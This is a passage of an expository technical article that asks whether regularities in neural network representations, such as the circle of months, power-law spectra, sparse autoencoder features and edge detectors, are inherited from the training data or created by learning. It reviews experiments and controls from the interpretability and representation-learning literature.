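# Whether Regularities in Neural Network Representations Are Inherited from Data or Created by Learning

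## The regularities and the terms needed to describe them

A neural network turns each input, such as a word or a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers) at every layer. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Networks trained by different groups, with different designs and for different purposes, often develop the same patterns in their representations or in their weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A pattern that recurs in this way is a regularity, and researchers disagree about where many of them come from.

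*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the months of the year in calendar order around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same circle in word embeddings made from Wikipedia. These embeddings are far simpler than language models, since each word gets one fixed vector and training uses only counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. Those counts are enough to produce the circle, so the circle alone doesn't show that the language models worked out that the year repeats.

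A regularity is inherited if the data already contain it and created if learning adds it. If the circle is inherited from English text, it should appear in any method that captures the counts, whatever the method's design, and disappear when the corpus has no seasons in it. If learning creates the circle, it should survive a change of corpus and shift when the network's design changes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the insides of trained networks mainly reflect their data, the study of networks may turn out to be a study of data and of the processes that generate it.

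"Circle" here describes only the arrangement of twelve points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the similar ring of weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They found that the models they tested treat the days as seven separate states, and they saw no sign that the arcs between the days stand for times in between.

### The regularities

The same question arises for a whole family of patterns:

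- Networks trained on images develop edge detectors, units that respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle.
- Words for cyclic concepts lie on circles, while pairs of words that differ in one attribute form parallelograms, so that the step from "man" to "woman" nearly equals the step from "king" to "queen".
- Many properties, such as the truth of a statement or the latitude of a city, correspond to straight directions in the space of representations.
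- Representations of numbers contain components that repeat with a fixed period, so that 3, 13 and 23 have something in common that 4 lacks.
- A layer can encode more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition, and the overlapping directions then fall into recognizable arrangements, such as three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other.
- Words for nested categories, such as "animal", "bird" and "sparrow", take positions that reflect the nesting.
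- The variance of representations, measured direction by direction, falls off as a power law; Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, list reports of this from vision models, large language models and the visual cortex of mice.
- Weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra, with far more very large eigenvalues than a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers would have.
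- The error of a network on new examples falls as a power law when the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing effort grows.

### Variance, directions and whitening

Several of these descriptions rest on a little linear algebra, which four made-up representations of two numbers each are enough to show: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is zero. The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary, alone and together. Each diagonal entry is the average square of one coordinate, here (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two coordinates, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. So

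$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its eigenvalues in decreasing order. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so this cloud of points is long along (1, 1) and thin along (1, −1). A weight matrix $W$ need not be square, so for weights "spectrum" refers to the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$.

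The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the principal components of the data. In the example, the first component carries 9/10 of the total variance, so keeping only the position along it loses little. Researchers usually make pictures of representations by projecting vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates onto two or three principal components and plotting the result. The circle of months is one such picture. It accurately shows the data along the components it includes, but it doesn't show how the data vary in other directions.

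The Gram matrix holds the dot product of every pair of points, including each point with itself. A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The dot product of (3, 3) with itself is 18, with (−3, −3) it is −18, and with (1, −1) it is 0. The four points give a four-by-four matrix whose nonzero eigenvalues are 36 and 4. Dividing these by the number of points gives 9 and 1, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The nonzero eigenvalues match in this way for any centred data, so a table of similarities between words fixes the geometry of the words up to a rotation or reflection.

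Whitening is a linear transformation that gives data the identity matrix as its covariance, so the variance is 1 in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) describes one version, which multiplies each point by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This divides the point's position along each principal component by the square root of that component's eigenvalue. In the example, this divides by 3 along the long diagonal and by 1 along the short one. The point (3, 3) moves to (1, 1), (−3, −3) moves to (−1, −1), and the other two stay where they are, so the long thin cloud becomes the four corners of a square. Any rotation of the square would also be white, so the same data has many whitening transformations.

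Whitening is useful in experiments because it removes one data statistic (a quantity computed from the data without any network) and leaves others intact. The four points still form a square, a shape that the covariance matrix does not distinguish from a round cloud. A regularity that appears in a network trained on whitened data cannot be copied from unequal variances or pairwise correlations in the input.

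### Power laws, heavy tails and Zipf's law

A quantity follows a power law if it falls as a fixed power of rank or size, for example

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_1 k^{-\alpha},$$

where $k$ is the rank and $\alpha$ the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$ the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Taking logarithms gives $\log \lambda_k = \log \lambda_1 - \alpha \log k$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which is why researchers plot these quantities on logarithmic axes. If an eigenvalue is 1 at rank 10 and 0.001 at rank 1,000, it has dropped by three factors of ten while the rank rose by two, and the exponent is 1.5. Real spectra are seldom straight from end to end. Nakamuta and Teramae therefore define a local exponent, the negative slope around a given rank, which can differ between the first few directions and the thousandth.

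A power law decays more slowly than an exponential. A quantity that halves with each step in rank falls to about a millionth of its first value after twenty steps, while one that falls as $1/k$ is still at a twentieth of its first value at rank $k = 20$.

The same contrast defines a heavy tail, which is a property of a distribution of values rather than of a ranked list. Under a Gaussian law, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, and only about one in 16,000 lies more than four away. If the share of values beyond a threshold instead falls as the threshold to the power −2, doubling the threshold cuts the share to a quarter, from one in 22 to one in 88. A power law in a ranked list corresponds to a power law in the distribution of values. If the $k$-th largest value falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, the share of values above $x$ falls as $x^{-1/\alpha}$. The same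 data therefore give two different exponents, which are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

Zipf's law, a power law known long before anyone trained a neural network on text, holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word should therefore appear about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" is the most common word and occurs 69,971 times. The law predicts 34,986 occurrences for the second most common word, "of", which occurs 36,411 times. It predicts 23,324 for the third, "and", which occurs 28,852 times, nearly a quarter more than predicted.

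Zipf's law is a good rough description of word frequencies, but it does much less well under a strict test. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* reports that rare words follow a steeper line, with an exponent above two. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three exact versions of the law to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg, and the most successful version passed for a little over 40% of them. Random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" that roughly obey Zipf's law. A power law by itself is therefore weak evidence about causes, and finding one in the text and another in the network does not establish that the network's power law comes from the text's.

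### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Word frequency ignores which words keep company with which. Co-occurrence counts supply that: they record how often two words appear near each other, say within a window of a few words. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, however, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together with the probability one would expect if they were independent:

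$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

A textbook appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, uses a small table of Wikipedia counts with 11,716 co-occurrences. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, and "cherry" and "pie" 442 times. But "information" appears in 7,703 co-occurrences and "data" in 5,673, so they would occur together about 3,730 times by chance alone. Their PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.09. "Cherry" and "pie" are much rarer, but they occur together about 21 times as often as expected by chance, for a PMI of 4.38. "Cherry" and "computer" occur together about a hundredth as often as expected, for a PMI of −6.7.

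PMI has two awkward habits. It runs to minus infinity for pairs that never meet, and it gives very rare words inflated scores. A common repair for the first is to replace all negative values by zero. Karkada and colleagues work with a different relative of PMI,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which stays between −2 and 2. For "information" and "data" it comes to 0.065, the same as the PMI in natural logarithms to three decimals. For "cherry" and "pie" it gives 1.8 where the natural-log PMI is 3.0, so the two agree well only for pairs that meet about as often as chance predicts. The whole table of such values, one row and one column per word, is a matrix, and it has eigenvectors and a spectrum like any other.

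### Linear probes

Researchers often want to know whether a representation contains some property, such as the year an event took place. The simplest test is a linear probe, which is a linear regression or linear classifier trained to predict the property from the representation while the network stays frozen.

Suppose a property has the values 6, −6, 0 and 0 at the four points from before. A linear probe can recover it perfectly by adding the two coordinates. Now suppose the property is "lies on the long diagonal", which is true for (3, 3) and (−3, −3) and false for the other two points. The representation contains this information in nonlinear form, but no linear probe can recover it, because both pairs have their midpoint at the origin and so no straight line can separate them.

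A probe with as many adjustable weights as examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so it should be judged by its score on examples held back from fitting. Even a good score on those examples doesn't show whether the network uses the property the probe predicts.

### What can vary in learning

The tools so far apply to both data and networks. To separate the two, we also have to say what "learning" consists of. Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Apart from the data, four parts of such a system can vary. The architecture is the formula that turns inputs and weights into outputs. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights, usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.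 The initialization is the choice of starting weights, which is normally random.

The architecture, loss, optimizer and starting weights can all affect which solution a model learns, even when the data are fixed and the fit is perfect. Take a model with two weights and output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount on this example, so it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and from (1, −1) to (2, 0). An optimizer that minimizes the loss over the first weight before changing the second goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0). If the loss includes a small penalty on the squares of the weights, gradient descent ends close to (1, 1) from any starting point. If the architecture forces the weights to be equal, only (1, 1) fits the example. Inductive bias is the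 general name for whatever favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

Such comparisons are hard with real data because nobody knows the true rule behind the data. The experimenter does know the rule in a teacher-student setting, where a fixed function, the teacher, generates the targets and a network, the student, learns to reproduce them. For example, Nakamuta and Teramae draw inputs whose variance along the $k$-th direction falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, and use a linear teacher whose squared strength along the same direction falls as $k^{-\beta}$. They can then change the inputs and the teacher independently, which is not possible with natural text or photographs.

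In the lazy regime of training, the weights and internal representations stay close to their initial form, although the output changes enough to fit the data. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the representations change substantially. A scale factor on the output can determine which regime occurs. Suppose a network has two weights and output $c\,(aw - 1)$. It starts at $a = w = 1$, where the output is 0, and is trained to output 1. Gradient descent in small steps keeps $a$ and $w$ equal, so training ends at $w = \sqrt{1 + 1/c}$. The weight $w$ therefore grows from 1 to only 1.005 when $c = 100$, but to 3.3 when $c = 0.1$.

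Because the weights move so little in the lazy case, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the whole of training:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

In the toy network, this approximation correctly predicts a final weight of 1.005 for $c = 100$, but its prediction of 6 for $c = 0.1$ is badly wrong. Simon and colleagues show the same contrast in a larger network by reproducing a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which the student has 200 hidden units and the teacher has three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, even though the loss falls.

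In very wide networks, dividing the output by the square root of the number of units leads to lazy training, while dividing it by the number of units leads to feature learning. A lazy network's internal representations are essentially the ones its random starting weights produce from the data, so a pattern in them was there before training began.

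## What "inherited" and "created" mean, and which experiments separate them

Training turns five ingredients into a representation:

$$R = F(\text{data},\ \text{architecture},\ \text{loss},\ \text{optimizer},\ \text{seed}).$$

The seed is the number that fixes every random draw, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The last four ingredients together make up the learner. Apart from rounding, the same five ingredients always give the same representation, so any difference between two networks comes from at least one of them. An experiment on the origin of a regularity changes one ingredient, keeps the rest and checks what happens to the regularity. Four outcomes matter:

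| Verdict | Change the data statistic, keep the learner | Change the learner, keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The pattern changes along with the statistic | The pattern stays |
| Created | The pattern appears even where the statistic lacks it | The pattern changes or disappears |
| Selected | The network can show only patterns that the data still contain | The network shows a different one of the patterns in the data |
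| Jointly produced | The effect depends on the learner | The effect depends on the data |

A linear autoencoder trained on the same four points, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), reduces each point to a single number and then reconstructs the point from it. To keep the squared error low, the network must use that number to record the point's position along the long diagonal. If the points were spread mainly along the other diagonal, the code would record position along that one instead, but changing the random seed doesn't change the direction. The direction is therefore inherited from the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix doesn't favour either sign, though, and whether (3, 3) gets a positive or a negative code depends on the starting weights, so the sign of the same code is created by the initialization.

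Suppose we keep the points but change the loss so that errors along the short diagonal count a hundred times as much. The best code is then the position along the short diagonal. Both diagonals are eigenvectors of the same covariance matrix, and the loss determines which one the best code uses.

### A verdict needs a named statistic

Now suppose these points are whitened, and the target $y$ is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A network with a nonlinear hidden layer can learn this target, and a direction in that layer then separates the two pairs.

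The input covariance doesn't contain that direction. Neither coordinate correlates with the target, since the average of $x_1 y$ is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 and the average of $x_2 y$ is also 0. However, the average of $x_1 x_2 y$ is 1. The direction therefore looks created if the network is compared only with the input covariance, but including the targets in the comparison reveals its source in the data.

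Besides the targets, a pattern can go unnoticed in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a language model reads. If the tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, the model receives a grouping that the original string of characters lacks. Whether the tokenizer counts as data or as architecture is a convention, but the choice can change whether a pattern is classed as inherited or created. The process that generated the data can also have hidden states, such as an unrecorded season behind a record of daily weather. A network that tracks the season represents more than how often one kind of weather follows another, but the season was already part of the process that generated the data.

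A statistic can also be too rich. The entire training set, including the targets, is itself a data statistic, and it contains, in some form, almost everything a network needs for its task. Calling a regularity "inherited" is therefore informative only when the statistic is much smaller than the dataset, such as a covariance matrix or a table of word pairs.

### Why percentage shares fail

It is tempting to ask how much of a regularity comes from the data and how much from the architecture. Here is an invented experiment, with probe scores in points above chance:

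| | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 85 | 0 |
| Scrambled data | 0 | 0 |

If the starting point is scrambled data and architecture B, restoring the data adds nothing to the score, and then switching to architecture A adds 85, so the whole gain seems to come from the architecture. If the switch to A comes first, it adds nothing, and restoring the data then adds 85. Both calculations are correct, so the share of the score attributed to the data is either 0% or 100%, depending on the order of the changes.

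Analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for such tables, avoids the dependence on order. It splits the squared deviations from the overall average into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. Here each part is a third. If we add an architecture C that behaves just like A, the data's part rises to a half and the other two parts each fall to a quarter. The original networks have not changed, so the percentages depend on the experimenter's choice of architectures as much as on the cause of the score.

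The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, he wrote, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin also stressed that an analysis of variance holds only for the mix of genotypes and environments in the sample.

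Dividing credit into shares makes sense when the effects of data and architecture add. If the four scores were 85, 45, 40 and 0, intact data would raise the score by 45 points with either architecture, and architecture A would raise it by 40 points with either dataset. An experimenter has to measure all four combinations to find out whether the effects add.

### Changing one side at a time

del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, kept a transformer fixed and changed its data. (A transformer is the architecture behind most language models; its attention mechanism lets each position in a sequence draw directly on others.) The model sees an image of three to ten simple objects and fills in missing words in a description, such as the shape of the red object. The training images leave out some combinations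 of shape and colour, and the test asks about those.

With 8 colours in the training data, the model correctly names the shapes in new combinations far less often than guessing would. With 216 colours, its accuracy is up to 89 percentage points higher. The number of images doesn't explain this difference. Adding more images with 8 colours makes the model slightly worse, and training on 216 colours with a quarter of the images works much better than training on the full 8-colour set.

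The data also changed the geometry of this transformer's representations. When the mutual information between attributes was lower, meaning that an object's colour revealed less about, say, its shape, the representations were more parallel. That is, a change in one attribute moved the representation in a similar direction whatever the other attributes were. The experiment doesn't show whether another architecture would respond in the same way. It also doesn't completely isolate mutual information, because adding colours makes the combinations harder to memorize too. Removing one statistic exactly, as researchers do when they whiten images before training, gives clearer evidence about that statistic's effect.

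The reverse design keeps the data fixed and changes the learner. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares transformers with state-space models, which compress all earlier input into a running summary. The task is to estimate an unknown linear rule from a stream of noisy examples. Among the simplest one-layer versions, the best attention model weights all the examples in its window equally, while the best state-space model gives older examples exponentially less weight. Both receive the same stream, so this difference comes from the architecture. In the paper's experiments, practical models from each family showed the same tendency as their one-layer version.

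If two learners trained on the same data develop different regularities, this shows that the learner matters. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that a regularity is inherited from the data, because both learners can share a bias that produces it. For example, nearly all modern networks are trained with gradient descent.

A third approach computes the pattern directly from raw counts, without a network, as Karkada and colleagues did for the circle of months. If the pattern appears, the counts are sufficient to produce it, but a trained network may still obtain it another way. The calculation also introduces some bias, because taking the leading eigenvectors of a table favours directions with large variance and makes them perpendicular. Researchers also use raw-count baselines for number representations, and for hierarchies they check whether randomly assembled categories give the same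 geometry.

### An experiment that changed both sides

The best-known experiment to vary both data and architecture concerns in-context learning, which is a behaviour rather than a geometric pattern. A model learns in context when it picks up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models acquired this ability without being explicitly trained for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the transformer architecture or the training text caused this ability.

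Each sequence consists of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network must predict. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth image's character also appears three times among the first eight, much as a rare name appears several times in one news story and then not for months. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can succeed either by memorizing the labels or by looking back at the examples. The test uses characters the network has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorized labels don't help and guessing is right half the time.

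More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less memorization, as did raising the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. Chan and colleagues also gave the classes Zipfian frequencies and varied the exponent. At exponent 0, where all classes are equally common, the transformer learned in context but memorized nothing. As the exponent rose, in-context learning declined and the network memorized the common classes. Near exponent 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it did both, although Chan and colleagues note that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

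They then replaced the transformer with two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. These had the same depth, layer size and number of parameters as the transformer, and they received the same bursty data. Neither did better than chance in a broad search over training settings. Only the transformer succeeded, and only on suitable data, so the result looked just like the invented table.

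Recurrent networks can learn in context from bursty data, contrary to the earlier result. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the burstiness test on thirteen architectures in 1,512 training runs. In their best runs, all three recurrent networks learned in context when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, and one did so at 50%. They still failed on average, and their successful runs took about 30,000 training steps, while the stronger architectures needed fewer than 10,000. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences.

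So Lee and colleagues' results weaken the claim about architecture but not the one about data. Recurrent networks can learn in context, though architecture affects how easily and how soon the ability appears. Even two transformers differed. When half the sequences were bursty, the Llama 2 design strongly favoured in-context learning and the GPT-2 design didn't. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how the two designs encode position. Concluding from a score of zero that an architecture cannot learn in context assumes that the search over training settings was thorough enough.

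Arda and colleagues prove that a state-space model reaches the same rate of error as attention with less memory when the relevant earlier item sits at a known position. But it needs exponentially greater width than attention when it has to find the item by its content. Which architecture is better therefore depends on how the data are generated.

### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights has an architecture and receives data but has learned nothing. If a pattern already appears in such a network, training can't be its only source. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from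 a large learned dictionary. Many latents seem to stand for something recognizable, such as the colour black.

Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A separate language model described what activates each latent, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

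The trained and random models received similar scores across sizes and layers. A further control replaced the usual vector for each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to about chance (two sample latents scored 0.503 and 0.497). This control explains much of the result, because a random transformer still receives the same vector every time the word "papers" appears, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "papers". The noise removes that consistency, and the interpretable latents disappear. High average scores are therefore inherited from a simple data statistic, namely which word appears at which position.

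Training increases how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words, which the average score doesn't measure. Heap and colleagues found that this spread grows from layer to layer in the trained models but stays low in the random ones. One latent in layer 16 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to many different numbers in street addresses and similar references, and still scores 0.957. Latents from the random models mostly respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "trainers" or "Stark".

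The reason random weights preserve so much structure is less clear, but part of it is simple algebra. If an input is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$ plus transformed noise, which is again a sparse mixture of the same features. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers can also make data look sparser than it was. The experiments don't show which effect matters more in transformers.

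The replies mostly accepted the measurements but disputed their importance. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, relays the view of several interpretability researchers that the results are valid but partly reflect the scoring method. Single-word latents are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score. Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They too found many single-word features in the random network, could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of words alone would produce. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

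The sparse autoencoder used to measure representations also needs controls, because it is itself a trained network with its own biases and random seed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and left the language model unchanged. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for predicting known concepts from single latents.

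They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared when the seed changed. A list of features from a single autoencoder therefore mixes properties of the language model with artifacts of the autoencoder.

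A pattern's absence from an untrained network also doesn't show that learning created it. The pattern needs training to appear, but it may still be inherited, because training is how a network takes in the statistics of its data. Randomly chosen word vectors, for example, lack the circle of months, but trained vectors may inherit it from the data.

### "Many different networks show it, so learning creates it"

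The argument is that the pattern must come from learning, because networks with different architectures, seeds and objectives all arrive at it and learning is what they have in common. This assumes that the networks really agree and that they share nothing else that could explain the agreement.

The networks being compared usually have a lot in common. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a convolutional network and a transformer start from different random weights and learn from the same images. Their coordinates look unrelated, but the networks have the same training data and objective. If a pattern survives every change of architecture and seed while the data stay the same, it is evidence for inheritance according to the table of verdicts. Shared data would produce the agreement even if learning added nothing.

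Using different datasets doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Two collections of English text have almost the same common words and word pairs, and photographs show many of the same objects that captions describe. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) builds on this overlap. It proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across text and images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images, text and sounds as partial views of one underlying world. The hypothesis therefore implies that models inherit their common pattern from the world's structure through their data, and it doesn't support the idea that learning creates the pattern.

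*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the convergence of models. A more modest reading, that models converge on the structure of whatever process generates their observations, is enough for the question of where regularities come from.

One common way to measure how strongly two models agree is to find each item's nearest neighbours in both models and calculate what fraction they share. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, the overlap expected by chance is about 1%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the two full Gram matrices, so it reflects the overall layout of the items and not only which items are close together.

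In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked such measures against chance by shuffling which items correspond. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using larger models and searching many layers for a good match can inflate the scores. After correction, overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but the share of neighbours in common still rose. Larger models agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

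*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the newest reply, shows that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity when applied to the best score over all layers. Whether overall layouts converge therefore remains undecided. The same paper discusses *Back into Plato's Cave*, which reported that shared neighbours become scarce in larger test sets and inferred that models share only coarse structure. At least part of that drop occurs because the ten nearest neighbours among a million photographs lie much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so a comparison using a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions as the set grows.

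Low similarity can mislead too, because two equally good codes can have quite different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four artificial neurons that encode a position on a ring. Turning all four preferred positions by the same angle $\varphi$ loses no information, and a linear readout can still recover every position. But the dot product between the representations of two points a quarter-turn apart is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is 0 when $\varphi = 0$ and 1/2 when $\varphi$ is 45 degrees.

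Architecture can also make models similar before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that randomly initialized models resemble one another more than trained ones do. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and language statistics.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with one that reads in both directions. The three were more similar to one another than to the fourth when measured by centred kernel alignment, and architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the data did. A comparison of shared neighbours didn't separate the groups. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only four models and differences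 in architecture were tied to differences in training data.

Conwell and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison for vision. They measured how well many models' representations predict human brain responses to photographs, comparing models that differ in architecture, objective or training images while other factors stay the same. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the responses nearly equally well, and the training images made the largest and most consistent difference. This result fits the view that much of what successful vision models share comes from their data, although the study measured agreement with brains rather than agreement between networks.

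Even when the data are identical, the learning method can determine which properties of the representations match across runs. Consider a linear autoencoder with two hidden units. It finds the plane that contains the two leading principal components, but any invertible mixture of the two coordinates reconstructs the data equally well. Separate runs therefore find the same plane, but the distances between encoded points can differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves a related result for linear autoencoders, that the training procedure determines which kinds of similarity hold reliably across runs. In a simple model of contrastive learning, where a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, the objective determines this.

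*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a measured representation depends on both the trained model and its inputs, so the choice of test items also matters. Two networks may represent photographs of animals similarly but random textures differently. To support the claim that learning creates a pattern, an experimenter would have to train networks on data that lack the suspected statistic, test them all on the same items, and still find the pattern.

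## Edge detectors learned from photographs, noise and synthetic images

A unit in the first layer of a vision network multiplies each pixel it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Plotting the weights as an image shows the unit's filter, or receptive field. After training on photographs, many filters consist of a light stripe beside a dark one. These filters are localised (the weights are close to zero outside a small region) and oriented (the stripes have a particular angle). Cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys have similar receptive fields. Localisation and orientation can have different origins.

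### Sparse coding of photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, $I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)$. All patches share the basis functions $\phi_i$, but each patch has its own coefficients $a_i$. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

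The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises codes that spread activity over many coefficients. One choice for the penalty was $S(x) = \log(1 + x^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, two coefficients of 1 give a total penalty of 1.39, while a single coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, which has the same sum of squares, gives 1.10. Training therefore favours basis functions that let a few coefficients describe each patch.

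Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the functions were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. They had whitened the photographs, apart from the finest detail, so the functions are very unlikely to be copies of the directions with the most variance.

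Principal components of similar photographs look quite different, because they extend over the whole patch. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and the phases record where the crests of each wave fall. An edge requires the crests of many waves to line up, so randomising the phases destroys edges. It preserves the covariance between pixels, which determines the principal components, so they stay the same. The first few look oriented whether or not the images contain edges, so an oriented filter is weak evidence that a network has learned from edges in its data.

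Olshausen and Field also kept the algorithm fixed and changed the data. Images made of a few bright pixels gave single-pixel filters, and images made of a few gratings gave gratings that fill the patch. Images made of Gabor functions, which are waves that fade away from a centre, gave Gabor functions. The sparseness penalty therefore recovers whatever sparse components the images contain, rather than imposing localisation or orientation on every dataset. Principal component analysis of the same photographs misses these components. In the terms used earlier, sparse coding selects these filters from the structure in the data.

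The exact form of the penalty matters less. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compares three methods on a million patches of natural images. All three learn oriented, Gabor-like filters, although those from sparse coding respond to a narrower range of angles. The comparison covers only methods that optimise for sparse or independent outputs, but image classifiers learn localised filters without such an objective.

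### Oriented units from uncorrelated noise

Ralph Linsker had obtained oriented units ten years earlier without any images. His 1986 paper *From basic network principles to neural architecture* describes a multilayer network whose input is random activity, uncorrelated between cells. The connections follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the activity at its two ends is correlated. A layer of orientation-selective cells forms even though nothing in the set-up favours any particular angle.

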